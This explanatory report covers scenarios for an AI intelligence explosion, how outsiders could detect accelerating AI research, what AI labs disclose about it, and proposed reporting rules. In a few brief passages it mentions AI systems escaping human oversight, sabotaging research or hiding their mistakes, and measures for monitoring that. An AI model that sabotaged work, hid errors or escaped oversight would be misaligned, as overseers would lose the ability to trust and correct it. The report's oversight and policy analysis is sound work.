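| Loop strength | Software and chip technology too weak without chip production | Software strong enough at first | Software strong enough for much longer |
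| Cycle time | Factory building sets the early pace | Short for software, still long for hardware afterwards | Software gains shorten the hardware cycles |
| Software gain before it levels off | Too slow to cause a burst | About 3 orders of magnitude | 6 or more orders of magnitude |
| Course of progress | Starts at about the pace of 2020–2024, then accelerates | A fast burst, a slow period, then acceleration | A burst over months, followed by fast hardware growth |

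All three can end with extremely fast growth, because the hardware ceilings are so high. In the gradual scenario, effective compute starts doubling in months or less only after a long industrial expansion. At one doubling a year, chip production on Earth would take about 17 years to reach its ceiling, so it could still be growing long after software had stopped improving.

The scenarios leave out an important case, in which the software loop is too weak on its own but becomes strong enough with better chips. By Forethought's percentages, this case has a 25% chance, compared with 15% for the conditions behind the gradual scenario. Progress would probably be faster than in the gradual scenario because it would not have to wait for robots to build factories, but each cycle would still include many months of chip manufacturing.

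Davidson and Houlden's simulation also gives about a 40% chance of more than three years of AI progress within four months, and about a 10% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. Six orders of magnitude count as six years of progress, so the chance of gaining that much within a year should be between the 20% and 60% reported earlier.

### What a software burst leaves behind

A software burst may end because ideas run out, experiments need more chips, or algorithms approach their ceiling, but the AI it has produced can keep working. If software efficiency has risen 1,000-fold, existing chips can do about 1,000 times as much AI work as before. Companies can move much of that work from algorithms to chip design, robot control and factory planning. Each new chip also contributes more to the hardware loops because it benefits from the same efficiency gain.

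Software can therefore speed up the physical loops even if it stops improving, as long as it first reaches the point where AI can do all the thinking for the self-copying robots and factories in *The Industrial Explosion*. If it stopped improving just before that point, the physical loops would still depend on human workers.

If a burst lasts six months and a chip factory started at the end of it takes three years to build, the next large increase in computing power comes three and a half years after the burst began. If AI had found ways to build the factory in one year, the increase would come after 18 months. Forethought does not calculate how much a given software gain would shorten such delays. Better designs and simulations can reduce the number of physical tests, but AI of any ability would still have to wait for the first robots and machine tools.

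### Who gains power

Forethought expects a broader explosion to spread power more widely. A software explosion could put the owner of the most AI chips and the best algorithms far ahead of everyone else. If progress also required better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence through their parts of the chip supply chain. An explosion that required more factories could favour countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, and perhaps authoritarian states in general. On Forethought's podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such states could lose the race to general AI and still achieve industrial dominance.

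Rivals would have the best chance of catching up in the bumpy scenario, where the slow period after the software burst gives them time to build factories and develop or copy better AI. In the rapid scenario, the leader's AI would already be designing robots and chip factories before others caught up. The leader would still need materials and machines from abroad, so countries that supplied them could demand a share of the gains, at least until the leader learned to make its own.

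## What outsiders could see of each loop

Rival companies and governments can respond to an intelligence explosion only once they know about it, and some improvement loops are easier to see than others. Outsiders can watch a chip factory being built for years before it makes a chip, but a better training method can multiply the work a data centre does without changing anything outside the building. The software loop, which has the shortest cycle time, is therefore also the easiest to hide.

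### Signs of physical expansion

A company that builds a large data centre has to clear land, put up buildings, install cooling equipment and find a power supply. Commercial satellites can photograph most of this. The company also needs permits, which local authorities often publish, and usually a grid connection, which it has to request well in advance. Its chips come from a few suppliers that report their sales every quarter. If the company is publicly traded, it also has to report its capital spending.

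| Sign | When it appears | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and requests for grid connections | Before construction | Whether the company will go ahead |
| Satellite images | During construction | Which chips the building will hold |
| Suppliers' sales and spending | Every quarter | Where the chips go |
| AI companies' capital spending | Every quarter | How much computing power the money buys |
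| Electricity use | Once the site is running | What the chips are calculating |

Epoch AI combines satellite images, permits and company statements to track the largest AI data centres. In September 2026 it ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment visible from above gives a rough idea of how much power a site can use. The margin of error is wide because fans of the same size can run at different speeds, and operators install spare equipment. Permits for generators and grid connections provide a check. An estimate that was off by a factor of two would still reveal a tenfold expansion, but could easily miss a 30% one.

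Plans for data centres become public early enough for people to stop them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Developers have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years. Permits therefore give the earliest warning, but they overstate how much computing power companies will end up with.

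### Whether construction gives warning

Even if an intelligence explosion needed new factories that took years to build, outsiders might not recognise it in time to prepare, because a building boom is already under way. Chan and colleagues note that leading AI companies are spending more, as a share of American output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. The companies are investing for ordinary commercial reasons, and another huge data centre would look much the same whether human managers or AI had planned it.

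The growth of the chip supply doesn't distinguish the two cases either. The world's AI computing capacity already doubles about every seven months, faster than the self-copying economy in Binder's main estimate, which doubles about once a year. Today's rate is possible because companies are moving money, factory space and electricity into AI from the rest of the economy, and they will eventually run out of resources to move. In a self-copying economy, the supply of electricity, steel and machine tools would also double every year or so. If all three grew that quickly while the number of industrial workers barely changed, that would be much better evidence of a chip-production loop than the construction of more data centres.

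Unusually fast construction is weaker evidence, since xAI and Tesla have already finished large projects in under six months without robot builders. The earliest stage of an industrial explosion would be especially hard to recognise, because AI would be directing human workers and satellite images can't show who gives the instructions.

The construction of new factories gives outsiders useful warning if software and chip design cannot speed up progress by themselves. If a burst of software progress comes first, the factories will appear only after AI has improved enormously.

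### A tenfold gain in an unchanged building

Suppose a data centre the size of Colossus 2 can run 100,000 AI researchers, and a software advance lets each one run on a tenth of the computing power. The same chips can then run a million. The building is no bigger, and if the chips were already busy, its electricity use hardly changes. To get the same increase from hardware, the company would have to build nine more data centres of that size, which would together use about 8,500 megawatts and be obvious to outsiders.

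Outsiders can underestimate a company's progress when its computing power and software improve together. If the company doubles its computing power and makes its software ten times more efficient, the amount of AI work it can do rises 20-fold, but an analyst who tracks only its power supply sees a doubling.

A company can also expand its AI workforce without improving its software, by reassigning chips from other work. For example, the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. That shift may have been large or small, depending on the starting share, but it required no new construction. From outside, a data centre looks the same whether it is used to answer customers' questions, test algorithms or run AI researchers.

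The chip-technology loop is partly visible to outsiders. Chip design happens on computers, so AI could take over much of it without anyone outside the company noticing. But a new chip still has to be manufactured and tested, which gives outsiders some time to notice, whereas a software company can use an improvement the day it finds it. OpenAI, for example, described AI's contribution to its Jalapeño chip about six months before it planned to start using the chip.

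### What people can measure from outside

Outsiders can look for the effects of faster software research even if they cannot see the research itself. In the table, the first three signs are public, and the last three depend mostly on what the AI companies disclose.

| Sign | Who can measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores and task lengths | Anyone who can use the model | Hard tests run out, and unreleased models are missing |
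| Price of a given level of ability | Anyone | Hardware costs and profit margins also change |
| Price of renting AI chips | Anyone | Ordinary demand also raises it |
| Training efficiency | AI companies, and outsiders roughly | Companies rarely disclose training compute |
| Share of research that AI does | AI companies | Each company uses its own definition |
| Division of compute between uses | AI companies | Almost no published figures |

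Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest possible signal. METR's time horizon is one such measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's best model in March 2024 could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later the figure was 12 hours. But when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, it could say only that the horizon was "at least" 16 hours, because it did not have enough longer tasks. During a takeoff, when people would most need such tests, those designed for today's models are likely to run out of long enough tasks.

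A rising score also doesn't show what caused the rise. Suppose a new model performs as if it had 12 times the effective compute of the previous one. Its developer might have used six times as much compute and made training twice as efficient, or used twice as much compute and made training six times as efficient. Only the second case would suggest that software research was going unusually well. To tell the two cases apart, outsiders need to know how much compute went into each model, and Cunningham and colleagues say that estimates for models released since 2024 are uncertain.

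Prices are another clue to the pace of software progress, because more efficient software makes AI cheaper to run. According to an estimate that Chan and colleagues cite, the price of reaching a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level and the task. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware. The range is so wide that the pace of software progress could double without standing out in the price data. Companies can also cut prices to win customers, or keep them high while their costs fall.

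Todd's more unusual suggestion is to watch the price of renting chips. If better software lets a chip do twice as much valuable work, customers should be willing to pay more for an hour of its use, so prices will rise if algorithms improve faster than the supply of chips grows. He thought compute prices might already be rising. The reasoning is sound, but prices would also rise if more people wanted to use existing AI. And a company that ran an intelligence explosion on its own chips would not have to rent any, so rental prices might not reflect it.

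Sales figures also give little evidence of how fast research is moving, because they can rise when one company gains customers. Todd found that revenue from leading AI models was accelerating because of Anthropic, but he thought Anthropic's growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic argues in its essay that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only evidence from inside AI companies can. A month earlier, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the company had promised to publish more detail about how AI tools had sped up its work.

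The essay reports that in the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a more controlled test, the company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. This is strong evidence that AI has become very good at one clearly defined part of research, but the test doesn't measure how much of Anthropic's research consists of such tasks.

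Anthropic's index of research automation measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads, with people supervising only at a high level. The share was under 1% in February 2026. Chan and colleagues report that it rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure depends partly on how well AI can judge its own contribution.

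Even an accurate measure of AI's share of the work would be hard to convert into a speedup. If AI did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go about 1.35 times faster. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the work that people lead. It could be smaller if AI does some work that nobody would otherwise have done. For example, Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Presumably no one would have done that, so the fixes increased AI's share of the work without saving four years of anyone's time.

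In September 2026, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. More than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully still needed a person to step in, so a count of successes alone would exaggerate how much OpenAI could do without its staff.

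The companies' figures are hard to compare because Anthropic reports the share of work that AI leads, OpenAI reports the kind of task AI can do, and Google has said that it uses AI "to different degrees" in almost all its coding, technical design and research planning. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* proposes a list of the tasks that make up AI research, such as writing the code for an experiment or deciding which experiment to run next. The list would be modelled on O*NET, the American government's database of what each occupation involves. Companies could then sort their records of internal AI use by task, and researchers could ask staff at different companies how much AI helps with each task.

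### Surveys of researchers

Asking staff how much AI helps them takes little effort, but the answers are hard to interpret. The fourfold productivity gain mentioned earlier was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, and the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

METR has criticised an earlier survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that AI could not yet automate the company's research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but still wanted a larger sample, more detailed answer options and other evidence that would give earlier warning. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating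 all of it.

Even if staff judged their own productivity correctly, there is no agreed way to work out how much it speeds up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of roughly 40-fold, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this estimate and guesses that about fivefold would be enough. It interprets the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eightfold.

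The disagreement matters more as the reported gains grow. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by autumn 2026, Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. By two of these conversions, that gain would more than double the pace of progress, but by the third it would fall far short of doubling it. The 12-fold figure may be much too high, because it comes from informal polls and interviews.

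### Models that the public cannot use

Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. Tests of public models therefore show what a company could do some months ago. If progress inside the company became ten times faster, a four-month delay would leave outsiders more than three years of ordinary progress behind, rather than four months.

The best evidence on the size of this gap comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers interviewed about 15 employees and examined training compute, staffing, staff surveys, and scores for released and unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that they learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between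 July and October.

The scores of the unreleased models make it much harder to believe that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Someone looking only at public models could still argue this, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The unreleased scores raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 times the earlier rate, in one of Anthropic's own reports, to about 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

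That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR was nevertheless confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Outsiders couldn't have established that themselves, because they don't know how much compute Anthropic used.

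The assessment also showed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it at less than twofold. In the private version, the central estimate was only slightly under two. Anthropic thought this was probably an overestimate, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but readers could not have known how close to two that guess was. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration overall.

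Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and state its main conclusions freely, but it warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed.

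Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially damaging and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

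McCandlish's argument is reasonable for details of training methods. It is less convincing for aggregate figures such as the share of compute that runs AI researchers, which would tell a rival little about how to copy the results. But if a company suddenly moved half its research compute to running AI researchers, its rivals would conclude that this was worth doing.

METR was fairly independent. KSL reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. But Anthropic invited METR in and decided what it could see. The assessment also covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether other companies have sped up as much.

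### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union all have rules for developers of the most advanced AI. California's SB 53 deals with internal use most directly. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model escapes human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any such assessments, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's approach and takes effect in January 2027.

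The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market. Its code of practice asks developers to consider serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but it is debatable how far the law applies to a model that never leaves the company.

Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which indicators a company must report. For example, a developer could probably satisfy California's rules by explaining why its internal models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, without disclosing how much of its research those models did. Because these laws are about danger, they could miss a software loop that sped up a great deal before the company considered any particular model dangerous.

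Most information therefore still comes from companies that choose to publish it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these releases as patchy. It also warns that outsiders may struggle to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

### Proposals for better visibility

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that companies, governments and independent researchers could track. Several concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research or hide their mistakes. The table below lists the measures most useful for detecting a software loop. Its last column is partly a judgement.

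| Measure | What would suggest automation | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Division of compute | More of it runs AI for internal use | Staff may use AI wastefully |
| Compute as a share of research spending | A rising share | The company may just be buying chips for experiments |
| Number of researchers | A falling number | A growing company can automate and hire at once |
| How researchers spend their time | Less time coding, more time checking AI's work | Time-tracking software raises privacy concerns |
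| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | A faster fall each year | People may have found the improvements |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | A longer list with more important actions | The company may simply have become less careful |

Outsiders cannot rely on a single measure, such as the number of researchers. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have more than doubled each year while AI has taken over most of the coding, so anyone waiting for the workforce to shrink would have missed the change. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend combining the measures. A sharp rise in compute for internal AI use, together with faster efficiency gains, would be much stronger evidence of a software loop than either alone.

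Some of the work can start without the companies' help. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that independent researchers estimate staff numbers and the division of compute from public sources. For commercially sensitive figures, they suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, which might publish only totals for the whole industry. Totals protect trade secrets, but they could hide the most important case, in which one company may be pulling ahead. For example, if five companies of equal size report how much of their research compute runs AI researchers, and four report 10% while one reports 60%, the industry average is 20%. A government that collected the separate figures would know about the outlier, but its citizens and other countries would not.

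Cunningham and colleagues ask for the data needed to calculate whether the software loop can now sustain its own acceleration. The biggest gaps are how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how research spending is divided between people, experiments and AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also want to know how much compute went into each model since 2024 and how many staff are researchers rather than engineers.

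Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish their total research spending, but this figure would be misleading without information about prices. Suppose a company's research budget triples in a year while the average price of what it buys falls by a quarter. Its research effort has grown fourfold. If its algorithms have also become four times as efficient, the returns to research, *r*, are 1, the threshold for acceleration after full automation. An analyst who ignored the fall in prices would think research effort had only tripled and calculate an *r* of 1.26. No existing price index suits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly and wages do not, so they suggest that companies publish their own index alongside their spending.

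Chan and 21 co-authors, including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, want governments to consider making reports of this kind compulsory. Companies would give governments and independent auditors standard information to help them judge how likely an intelligence explosion is, notice when one starts, and check whether people still control the research. The information for judging likelihood would include evidence on whether compute, data or long training runs are holding progress back. The information for noticing a start would include the share of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of efficiency gains.

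Besides reports, they suggest that independent evaluators could test AI systems before companies start using them internally, or work inside the companies as inspectors do at American nuclear power stations. Evaluators would then not have to wait for public release, and an inspector could check figures that a company might otherwise choose to its own advantage. The strictest requirements would apply to companies whose AI is at the frontier of research ability or above some set level. Choosing that level would be difficult, because a low one would burden companies that pose little risk and a high one might take effect too late.

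Fixed reporting dates have a similar weakness. If a software burst lasted four months, a company that reported every three months might send only one report during it, and officials would need time to read it. A rule that also required immediate notice when an indicator crossed an agreed level, such as AI leading half of a company's research, would give officials more time to act.
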